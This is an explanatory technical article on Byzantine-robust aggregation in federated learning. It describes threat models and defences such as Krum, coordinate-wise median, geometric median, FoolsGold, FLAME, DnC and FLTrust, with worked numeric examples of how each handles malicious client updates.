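# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning: what a server can detect in client updates, and how shared optimizer state limits it

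## What does the server receive, and what can a malicious client send?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends a central server an update, a long list of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the uses of federated learning. Leaving the raw data with clients keeps it private, but also gives the server few ways to tell an honest update from a faulty or hostile one. Byzantine-robust aggregation tries to combine updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot ruin the model. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle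 about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors, and computer scientists now use it for any component that may misbehave arbitrarily.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and described its basic loop in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the model as a vector w of all its weights. At the start of each round, it sends w to a random fraction of the clients. Each client computes a result from w and its own data and uploads it. The server averages the uploads, usually counting clients with more data more heavily, and applies the average to w. It then sends the new w to the next random sample of clients.

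Clients upload either gradients or weight changes. In FedSGD, the simpler method, client i sends its gradient g_i, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss on that client's data changes as the weight increases. The server then takes one gradient descent step, w ← w − η · mean(g_i), where η is the learning rate. In FedAvg, each client takes several such steps locally, then sends the resulting change in the weights, Δ_i.

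After a single local step, Δ_i is just −ηg_i, so the two forms carry the same information. After several steps, it is −η times a sum of gradients, and only the first is computed at the model the server sent out. The client computes the rest at intermediate weights that the server never sees. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 steps, while a client with 60 examples takes 30, so two honest updates can differ greatly in length just because the datasets differ in size. McMahan and colleagues accepted this because communication was the bottleneck, and local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronized gradient descent. But local steps make updates harder to inspect, because a weight change after several steps is tied much more loosely than a single gradient to any quantity the server could predict.

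### Optimizers and what they remember

The step w ← w − ηg is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each gradient g comes from a random batch of examples. Earlier gradients affect the step only through the current value of w.

Momentum replaces the gradient by a running average of gradients:

m ← βm + (1−β)g, then w ← w − ηm.

With β = 0.9 the newest gradient gets a tenth of the weight, and a gradient from ten steps ago still gets about 3.5%. (Some software leaves out the factor 1−β, which makes m ten times longer at this β and changes nothing else if η shrinks to match.)

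Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, coordinate by coordinate:

m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g², then w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here m̂ = m/(1−β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1−β₂ᵗ) correct for the fact that both averages start at zero, t counts the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division evens out the scale of the coordinates, so a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 and one whose gradient is steadily 10 both move by about η per step. Because of this division, an error in v alone changes how far each weight moves, even if m is correct.

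An optimizer's state is the set of vectors it carries from one step to the next. Plain SGD has none, SGD with momentum has one vector with an entry for each model parameter, and Adam has two. In federated learning, the state can stay on the clients, stay on the server, or travel between them. In each case, something a client sent many rounds ago may still affect the current step.

### Why honest clients disagree, and why the server cannot check them

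Honest clients send different updates partly because their data differ. If one phone's owner types in slang and another's mostly writes work email, training a language model on each phone would change the model in different ways. Some of the disagreement between honest updates is batch noise, which averages out over rounds. The rest is heterogeneity, which persists over rounds because it comes from differences in the clients' data. The honest spread σ, the root-mean-square distance of the honest updates from their mean, measures the total disagreement. Formal guarantees for robust rules bound the error by a multiple of σ.

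In the early theory, honest updates differed only through sampling noise. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assumed that every correct machine samples from the same data, so each honest gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true one. This assumption is reasonable in a data centre but mostly false on phones, where a client whose updates differ greatly from the others' round after round may simply have unusual data. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, list such clients, along with software bugs and transmission errors, among the non-malicious sources of updates that look defective.

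The server cannot check a suspicious update by recomputing it, because it does not have the client's data. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even where machines could share data, repeating the calculation elsewhere defeats the purpose of distributing it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, suggests cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation as substitutes. For example, a phone might certify that it computed its update correctly from photographs taken by its own camera. This would help against a client that makes up its update, but less against data poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the data, for instance by swapping labels, and the unaltered training software correctly computes a gradient from it.

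### The usual threat model

A Byzantine client may send any vector, whether through fault or malice. It may also falsify anything else the protocol asks it to report. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for example, clients send a loss value along with the gradient, and Byzantine clients may choose both freely. Of the n clients in a round, f are Byzantine, and δ = f/n is their share.

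Most papers assume a powerful attacker. In *ProDiGy* (2025), a typical example, fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, but they collude and know both the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. The limit of one half comes from symmetry. Suppose five clients train honestly on one dataset and five colluding clients train just as consistently on a dataset they made up. The server receives two equal groups of updates and cannot tell from the vectors which group is honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that with a Byzantine majority, the attackers define what normal looks like. A rule can overcome this limit only by using evidence from outside the round's updates.

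*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a weaker threat model, in which malicious clients share what they know with each other but are not assumed to know the honest clients' updates. It also drops the assumption, unstated in most other papers, that the server is honest.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed 20 to 50% of clients were compromised. For Gboard, which has roughly one billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. For such systems they propose at most 0.1% for attackers who can only falsify data and 0.01% for attackers who break into the device and write the update themselves. Five years later, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also question whether such attacks are realistic. If ten clients are drawn from a hundred, an attacker would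 have to control about 71 of the hundred to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into the draw. They also doubt that attackers can see the honest updates in time, because attackers would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline. When they re-ran known attacks under practical constraints, the results became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset.

These are good reasons not to treat laboratory attack figures as forecasts. They are weaker reasons for dropping the strong threat model, since a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against one who knows less. The tiny percentages of malicious clients apply to networks of phones. If twenty hospitals train together and all take part in every round, one malicious client is 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such partners have contracts and professionally maintained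 software. Those protections make an attack less likely, but they don't change what a compromised partner could do.

An aggregation rule receives updates only from the clients in the current round, whose Byzantine fraction δ can differ from that of the whole population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) calculates how large that difference can be. Suppose 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients per round. By the paper's binomial approximation, the chance that at least five of the ten are Byzantine is about 0.16%, but over 1,000 independent rounds the chance of at least one such round is about 80%. With fifty clients per round, the chance that at least half are Byzantine in a given round falls to around one in a trillion. A round with that many Byzantine clients violates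 the assumption behind a guarantee, but the paper notes that it does not necessarily damage the model.

### Wrecking the model or hiding something in it

Untargeted attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs while preserving its overall accuracy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but otherwise works normally. An attack can also fall between these two types by making the model worse for one group of users but not for the rest.

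Untargeted attacks can be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78 to 82% under one. The operator has no unattacked copy for comparison and may assume that 80% is the best accuracy possible on the task. Backdoors are even harder to notice, because they don't show up in a test of overall accuracy and defences built against untargeted attacks often miss them.

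### Why the plain average fails

Blanchard and colleagues proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client, and the proof takes a line. Let the server compute any fixed linear combination λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the updates, with no λ equal to zero, and let U be whatever vector the attacker wants as the result. Client n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and the sum is exactly U. Choosing cleverer fixed weights does not help, because the attacker divides by whatever weight it has.

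For the plain mean, where λ = 1/n, let h be the mean of the other n−1 updates. Then Vₙ − h = n(U − h), so to move the average a given distance from h, the single client has to place its own update n times as far away. Among a thousand clients, that update will usually be an obvious outlier. The proof therefore shows that the mean has no defence, but it also suggests that the crudest attack is the easiest to catch. Attacks are harder to detect when f clients each contribute part of the shift and keep their updates within the honest spread.

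An attacker who knows the other clients' updates can craft its own more precisely. Without that knowledge, it can still do plenty of damage by sending a huge update in a random direction, since the mean over n clients moves by 1/n of whatever one client adds. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider full access to the others' updates unrealistic, but they note that updates change little from round to round once a model is close to convergence, so the previous round's updates give a fair estimate of the current ones.

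Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless found that training with the plain average converged under the shares of attackers they consider realistic, and they call it "highly robust". With 0.01% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9% on the CIFAR-10 image set and from 83.4 to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a handwriting set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns rounds in which a Byzantine client is present. If one client in 10,000 is compromised and the server draws 50 per round, only about one round in 200 contains an attacker, and training in the other rounds can repair the damage. Still, "highly robust" seems too strong when one client in 10,000 can lower accuracy by ten points, as on FEMNIST. The average remains the default in practice, and only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues tabulate list a Byzantine-robust rule.

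### Remove, re-weight or limit

The proof applies only when the weights are fixed in advance. Every robust rule avoids its conclusion by making a client's influence depend on what the client sent.

Some rules discard whole updates that look wrong, or discard extreme values one coordinate at a time. This removes an outlier's influence, but if the outlier was an honest client with rare data, the model learns nothing from that client. Accuracy can drop sharply as a result. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients holding differing shares of CIFAR-10, the plain average reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, which keeps a single client's update and drops all the others, reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages a larger selection of updates, reached 86.2%, so Krum's lower accuracy came largely from how many updates it discards.

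Other rules keep suspicious clients but give their updates less weight. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* treats these weights as learnable. With re-weighting, an honest client that the server misjudges loses only part of its contribution, but a misjudged Byzantine client keeps part of its influence.

A third approach limits every client's influence without trying to identify who is honest. Norm bounding, the simplest case, sets a maximum length τ and shrinks any longer update u to τ·u/‖u‖ before averaging. Each client then contributes at most τ/n to the mean, and all the Byzantine clients together contribute at most δτ. In the same comparison, this did not reduce accuracy. However, norm bounding does not restrict an update's direction, and the Byzantine clients can push the mean by up to δτ again in every round. It also depends on a good choice of τ,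 which is harder after several local steps because the honest client that took 300 steps may lose most of its update to a limit that the client with 30 steps never reaches.

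## How do rules that compare updates with one another work?

A norm bound compares each update with a limit that the operator chose in advance. Another large family of rules instead compares the updates from one round with each other. Most of these rules assume that honest updates are closer to each other than Byzantine updates are to them. They differ in how they define closeness and in what they do with an update that is far from the others.

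Suppose seven clients each send one number, as if the model had a single weight. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two Byzantine clients both send 10. A perfect rule would return the mean of the honest values, 1.02. The plain mean of all seven is 3.59. The two tens are easy to spot, so the example only shows how much accuracy each rule gives up while stopping a crude attack.

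### Choosing whole updates: Krum and Multi-Krum

A server can pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands only one Byzantine client. If there are two, one can send a vector so remote that the average of all updates moves far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, and the server picks it because the average always has the smallest total squared distance. A safer method examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the group whose updates are closest together. With n = 7 clients and f = 2 Byzantine clients, there are only 21 groups, but with n = 100 and f = 20 there are about 5 × 10²⁰, too many to check.

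Krum avoids both problems by ignoring distant updates when it scores each client. For every update Vᵢ, the server computes the squared distances to the other updates and adds up only the n − f − 2 smallest:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ.

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and ignores the rest. In the example, 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours count towards each client's score.

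| Update | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | **0.09** |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 (both) | 10, 1.4, 1.1 | 0 + 73.96 + 79.21 | 153.17 |

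Krum selects 0.9. The two updates of 10 are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's score also includes distances to two honest updates. In general, a Byzantine update has at most f − 1 other Byzantine updates as neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of the distances in its score are to honest updates.

Krum can still select a Byzantine update, but the proof limits how bad that update can be. To be selected, it must score no higher than any honest update, which keeps it near the honest ones. The proof must also rule out Byzantine clients inflating the scores of honest ones. Counting only n − f − 2 neighbours leaves f + 1 other updates outside each client's neighbourhood. Since only f clients are Byzantine, at least one of the updates left out is honest, so no Byzantine neighbour can be farther from an honest client than some other honest update already is.

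Blanchard and colleagues prove their result for n > 2f + 2, so two Byzantine clients require at least five honest ones, the number in the example. They also require the noise in honest gradients to be small compared with the gradient itself, which fails as training approaches a minimum and the gradient shrinks. The server's work grows as n²(d + log n), where d is the number of model parameters. With 100 clients and ten million parameters, comparing all 4,950 pairs of clients takes about 50 billion coordinate comparisons per round.

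Versions of Krum differ in how many neighbours they count. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts n − f − 1, one more than the original, which extends the tolerance to any f below n/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes the same change. In the example, the extra neighbour changes the scores of the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to 0.34, 0.27 and 0.30, so the rule now selects 1.0. Flower, a widely used federated-learning framework, keeps the original count in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*. Comparing published Krum results therefore requires checking which version produced them.

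In Krum, an update is suspicious if it is far even from its nearest neighbours. Krum discards four of the five honest updates in the example, which does little harm there. On real data, however, it usually selects an update from the region where updates are densest, so a hospital that treats a rare disease may never have its update selected.

Multi-Krum uses more of the updates than Krum because it averages m of them instead of returning one. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways to choose the m updates. In the version they analyse, the server runs Krum m times, removing the selected update after each run. This requires n − m > 2f + 2, and the example shows what can go wrong when that condition fails. After two selections, five updates remain and each score counts 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour. The only neighbour counted for each ten is the other ten, at distance zero, so the third selection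 is a ten.

The other version scores every update once and averages the m lowest-scoring updates. With m = 5, it returns the mean of the five honest values, 1.02. It takes about as much computation as a single run of Krum, whereas repeated selection takes m times as much. Blanchard and colleagues left its robustness as an open question, but this version became the usual meaning of "Multi-Krum".

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and they prove an error bound for every m up to n − f. The bound is never worse than their bound for Krum and improves as m grows large. They call this the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which seems too strong because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already bounded the error of the version with n − f − 1 neighbours,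 under a different definition of robustness. The comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues left little doubt that Multi-Krum works better than Krum in practice.

With m = n − f, Multi-Krum drops the f most isolated clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If the operator sets f = 20 as a precaution and all 100 clients are honest, the server discards 20 honest updates every round. Clients with the least typical data are the most likely to be dropped.

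### One coordinate at a time: median and trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each model parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the n values that clients sent for each parameter. For the trimmed mean, it removes the same fixed fraction of values from the top and bottom, then averages the rest.

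In the example, the median is 1.1. The trimmed mean, with two values removed from each end, is (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.4)/3 = 1.17. Both are slightly above the honest mean, the trimmed mean by more. The server doesn't know which end the attackers are on, so to remove the two tens it also has to remove 0.7 and 0.9, which leaves the three largest honest values. If the operator expected only one Byzantine client and removed one value from each end, a ten would remain and the trimmed mean would rise to 2.88.

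Both rules need an honest majority, n > 2f. The median then always lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the Byzantine values are. The median has no parameter for the number of attackers, while the trimmed mean needs an upper limit on f. Both rules need little computation, because sorting n values for each of d parameters takes on the order of d · n log n operations and neither rule compares every pair of clients.

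The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exclude values that rank as extreme within a single coordinate. An honest client with an unusual value for one parameter loses only that value. This is gentler than Krum, but it can erase knowledge that only a minority of clients have. Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare word. Five of seven honest clients never type the word and send 0 for that parameter, while the other two send −0.3 and −0.4. The mean is −0.1, so a model trained with plain averaging would slowly learn the word. The median is 0, as is the trimmed mean with two values removed from each end. If the same two clients are the only ones who use the word, the model never learns it, even though no client attacked.

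The example with the rare word also shows why Yin and colleagues assume that the gradients' skewness is bounded when they analyse the median. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the median and mean of a lopsided distribution differ. With N training examples per client, the median's error bound contains a term of order 1/N that the trimmed mean's bound lacks. This term becomes negligible once each client has at least as many examples as there are clients. However, Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw examples from one distribution. In the word example, the lopsidedness comes from differences between people, so giving every client more data of its own kind would not remove it.

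### Limiting the pull of distant updates: the geometric median

The geometric median carries the idea of a median over to whole vectors. It is the point z that minimises

Σ αᵢ ‖z − Vᵢ‖,

where αᵢ is client i's weight, usually its share of the training data. The only difference from the ordinary average is that the distances are not squared. When distances are squared, an update twice as far away pulls twice as hard on the result. Without the square, every update pulls with a force equal to its weight, from any distance. In one dimension the result is the ordinary median, so the example gives 1.1. At that point three values pull down and three pull up, and replacing the tens by ten million would change nothing.

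No formula gives this point directly in higher dimensions, so the server has to approximate it step by step. Weiszfeld's algorithm, the classical method, starts from a guess z and computes a weighted average in which each update's weight is αᵢ/‖z − Vᵢ‖. It then repeats the calculation with that average as the new guess. Starting from the plain mean in the example, the guess moves from 3.59 to 2.27, then 1.59, then 1.34, so three passes remove most but not all of the attackers' influence. Each pass takes about n · d operations, far fewer than Krum needs to compute pairwise distances when there are many clients.

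Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, turned this into a federated method called RFA. They chose the geometric median partly for privacy. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn a weighted average of the updates without seeing any single one. Each Weiszfeld pass computes a weighted average, so it can use this protocol. The server broadcasts the current guess z, each client computes its own distance from z and its weight, and the protocol returns the next guess. RFA also sets a small minimum for the distance, to avoid dividing by nearly zero when a client's update is very close to z. Pillutla and colleagues ran three passes per round, which required three times as much communication as plain averaging.

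The geometric median withstands arbitrary updates as long as they carry less than half of the total weight. RFA keeps this property only if clients compute their weights honestly, since the server cannot check them under encryption. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their threat model allows a client to send a poisoned update but requires it to follow the aggregation procedure, which excludes fully Byzantine clients. A server that receives unencrypted updates can avoid the problem by running the passes itself. It still has to decide whether to trust the dataset sizes used to set the αᵢ, because a client that claims a very large dataset gets a larger share of the weight.

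In 2019 experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, corrupted data reduced accuracy less under RFA than under FedAvg when the model was linear, but the two methods performed about equally well with a convolutional network and a text model. When corrupted clients sent updates designed to reverse the average, FedAvg diverged in nearly every setting, while RFA converged. The paper's theorem covers any corrupted share below one half, but only for least-squares problems in which all clients have the same data distribution. It also requires many clients per round so that random selection doesn't push the corrupted share past the limit. For 25% corrupted clients over 3.3 million rounds, Pillutla and colleagues put the required number at about 700 per round.

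The geometric median reduces a client's weight the farther its update is from the current centre, but never excludes a client entirely. An honest client with unusual data therefore keeps a small influence, and so does a Byzantine client.

### Distance first, then coordinates: Bulyan

Euclidean distance combines the differences over all parameters into one number, so many small differences can produce the same distance as one large one. Suppose an honest update has a million coordinates, each differing from the honest mean by about 0.01. The update then lies at a distance of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from that mean. A Byzantine update that matches the mean in every coordinate except one, where it is off by 10, lies at the same distance. Krum would give it about the same score as an honest update, although that coordinate deviates a thousand times more than honest ones do.

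El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the update closest to the rule's output into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, the server averages the n − 4f selected values nearest their median. An update with an extreme value for one parameter may survive the first stage, but the second stage excludes that value because it is far from the median.

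Bulyan needs many honest clients because it removes updates in two rounds. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the requirement for Bulyan built on Krum as n ≥ 4f + 3, so two Byzantine clients need at least nine honest ones. Bulyan therefore cannot run in the example with seven clients, where the first stage would keep 7 − 4 = 3 updates and the second would have to average 3 − 4 = −1 of them. With 100 clients and f = 20, the rule selects 60 updates and then averages only 20 values per parameter. (The 2021 paper uses a variant that keeps two fewer in each stage.) The server can compute the pairwise distances once and reuse them in every repetition of Krum, so the first stage still takes on the order of n²d operations, and the coordinate-wise work adds to that.

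Bulyan first removes updates that are far from the others, then removes extreme coordinate values from those that remain. Either stage can remove an honest client's contribution. The first may exclude a hospital with unusual patients, and the second may discard the few coordinates in which an otherwise typical client's data carried new information.

### When similarity is the warning sign: FoolsGold

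Krum and similar rules have trouble when honest clients' updates differ a lot and attackers' updates are alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, studied an extreme case with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one handwritten digit. The attackers were sybils, fake clients under one person's control, who trained on ones labelled as sevens. Under plain averaging, one sybil made the final model classify 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two sybils raised the figure to 96.2%. The increase was so large because two sybils outnumbered the only honest client that held any ones.

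Multi-Krum also did badly here, removing honest clients because their updates were widely scattered while the sybils' updates lay close together. FoolsGold, the rule Fung and colleagues proposed, instead treats similar updates as suspicious. If every honest client has its own kind of data, honest updates should point in different directions, and clients whose updates keep pointing the same way probably share a goal.

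FoolsGold measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. An attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective. Because batch noise can hide a common goal in a single round, the server sums each client's updates so far and computes the cosine between each pair of sums. It uses only the most important parameters in the model's output layer, which also keeps the n² comparisons practical for large networks. A client's suspicion value v is its highest cosine with any other client.

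The next step, which Fung and colleagues call pardoning, protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. When client j has a higher v than client i, the server multiplies their cosine by vᵢ/vⱼ in client i's record. Suppose an honest client has a cosine of 0.6 with a sybil, which has a cosine of 0.98 with another sybil. Pardoning lowers the honest client's value from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6/0.98 = 0.37, while the first sybil's value remains 0.98.

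To get a client's weight, the server subtracts its highest remaining cosine similarity from 1 and divides by the largest such result in the round, so that at least one client keeps full weight. It then stretches the values with a logit function, ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5 at the default setting, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. This makes the decision nearly all-or-nothing, since clients with a value of a below about 0.38 get no weight and those above about 0.62 get full weight. If the largest result in the round was already close to 1 before the division, the honest client in the example gets full weight, whereas without pardoning it would have kept only about 9%.

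FoolsGold does not need to know f or have an honest majority. In one test, it stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients, while Multi-Krum failed once sybils exceeded 33%. This does not contradict the limit of one half, because FoolsGold makes an extra assumption about how honest clients' data differ. If that assumption fails and each side trains on one shared dataset, both sides would look equally suspicious. The seven single numbers used earlier cannot test FoolsGold. They are all positive, so every pair has a cosine of 1 and the rule cannot tell them apart.

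FoolsGold was weakest against a lone attacker, because there was no accomplice sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. They also point out that colluders can make their updates differ in ways that cancel in the sum.

The honest clients at risk are those with near-duplicates, such as two clinics in one chain that see the same kind of patient. In a test on network-intrusion data with a single attacker, FoolsGold wrongly reduced the weight of an honest client. Fung and colleagues also varied how much data the clients had in common and found attack rates below 1% throughout, but attack rates do not measure how much weight honest clients lost. The main experiments also ran without the accumulated history. Summing updates over many rounds shrinks batch noise relative to the direction that clients share, so honest clients with the same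 data should look more like sybils as training continues.

### Filtering in several stages: FLAME

Backdoors are hard for all these rules to detect because a backdoored update can be almost the same as honest ones. *FLAME* (2021) combines three defences against them. First, the server groups the clients' submissions by the angles between them, using a clustering method that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. It keeps a cluster that contains more than half of the clients and discards the rest. Next, it shortens any update longer than the median to the median length. After averaging the accepted updates, it adds random noise to the model to blur any small malicious change that remains.

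Clustering removes updates that point in an unusual direction, and the length limit shrinks those that copy the honest direction but exaggerate the length. In the example, all seven numbers have the same sign, so clustering removes none of them. Their median length is 1.1, so 1.4 and both tens shrink to 1.1, and the average before noise is exactly 1.0. Unlike an ordinary norm bound, this limit needs no preset τ, because the server computes it from the round's own updates.

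FLAME needs a majority of clients to be honest, because both its clustering and its median length depend on one. Like Krum, it compares every pair of clients, so its computation grows as n²d. In its own evaluation, it reduced the success rate of a well-known backdoor attack to 0% on all three datasets, and that of another attack to 0.5%. On network-intrusion data, it stopped 13 different backdoors across 24 types of device while the model kept 99.8% accuracy. Among the defences compared, Krum, the median and FoolsGold each either let backdoors through or lost accuracy on the main task. The evaluation used the attacks of 2021, and its results may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

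The clustering stage excludes updates that point in an unusual direction, and the clipping stage shortens those longer than the median. A small group of honest clients with its own kind of data may form a separate cluster and be excluded from the round. Clipping affects many more clients, because up to half of the accepted updates can be longer than the median even when no one is attacking. Updates from clients that took many local steps are likely to be among them.

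### Looking for a shared direction: DnC

In a large model, f colluding clients can do damage without any of them standing out. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, honest clients' updates typically lie at distance 10 from their mean. Suppose 20 of 100 clients compute their updates honestly but then each add a shift of length 1 in the same direction. Their distance from the honest mean rises from 10 to about 10.05, a change no distance rule would detect. But the variance among clients along that direction rises from 0.0001 to about 0.16.

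Coordinate-wise rules don't exploit this, which can make their error much larger in high dimensions. Let s² be the largest variance of honest updates along any single direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that if the server can assume only this bound, the error of the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can be of order s√(δd), while the best possible rate is s√δ. The two rates differ by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two simple rules for their speed and their good performance in low dimensions. The gap is also often less serious than the factor of √d suggests. If honest updates vary equally in all directions, their total spread σ is s√d, so an error of s√(δd) equals σ√δ.

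Spectral filters find the direction in which the updates vary most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed one such filter, DnC (divide-and-conquer), in 2021. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, because analysing millions of parameters would take a lot of computation, and subtracts the mean of all updates from each one. It then computes the top singular vector, the direction along which the centred updates have the greatest total squared length. Each client's score is the square of its update's component in that direction. The server discards the updates with the highest scores, in a number proportional to f, and may repeat the procedure with other random coordinates. Finally, it averages the updates it kept in every pass.

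In the one-weight example there is only one direction, so the score is the squared distance from the plain mean of 3.59. Each of the two clients that sent 10 scores 41.1, and the highest honest score is 8.3, for the client that sent 0.7. DnC removes the two clients that sent 10 and returns the honest mean of 1.02. If the operator had told the server to remove three clients, it would also have removed the one that sent 0.7.

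DnC needs an honest majority and an estimate of f. With b sampled coordinates, a pass takes on the order of n²b operations when b is larger than n, and b can be far smaller than d. DnC flags updates with a large component along the direction of greatest variation, but honest groups can produce such updates too. If 20 of 100 phones belong to people who type in Welsh, their updates will share a direction that the other 80 lack, much as the colluders' updates did. The filter may then remove all 20, although none of them would have looked unusual by distance alone.

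## How do rules that use outside evidence or past rounds work?

A server needs evidence beyond a single round's updates to tell 20 honest clients who type in Welsh from 20 colluding attackers. It can check updates against a small trusted dataset of its own, or it can store each client's past updates and look for departures from their pattern. A trusted dataset can in principle protect a model even when most clients are Byzantine.

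### FLTrust and the server's own update

In the method that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed, the operator collects a small clean "root dataset" by hand. In every round, the server trains the current model on it, exactly as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score, the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀ with negative values set to zero:

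TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

Without that clipping, an update with a negative cosine would enter the sum with its sign reversed and still move the model. Next, the server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long vector. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights:

g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's own update is (1, 0).

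| Client | Update | Cosine with g₀ | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 36% |
| Honest | (1.2, −0.9) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) | 36% |
| Honest, unusual data | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Byzantine | (−10, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Byzantine | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 27% |

FLTrust returns (0.75, 0.22), while the plain mean is (−0.46, 1.62), which moves the first model weight in the wrong direction. The second Byzantine client still gets more than a quarter of the aggregation weight because its update points partly in the right direction, but FLTrust shrinks that update's length from 10 to 1. The honest client with unusual data gets zero aggregation weight. With the seven single numbers used earlier and a positive g₀, every rescaled update would equal g₀, so the clients would add no information.

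Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, including against attacks optimised for FLTrust itself. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40 to 60% of clients malicious, the models were as accurate as those FedAvg produced without an attack. On one version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FLTrust's error stayed at 4% when 60% of clients were colluding attackers. An attack built for Krum raised Krum's error on the same data from 10% to 90%. Cao and colleagues add that the root data must not diverge too much from the clients' data.

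### What happens when the trusted data are unrepresentative

Suppose the root dataset for a diagnostic model contains no patients with a certain disease. Training on it lowers the model's score for that disease in every case. Training at a hospital that treats the disease raises the score. If the parameters that control this score dominate the hospital's update, the update's cosine with g₀ is negative and FLTrust discards the hospital's update in every round.

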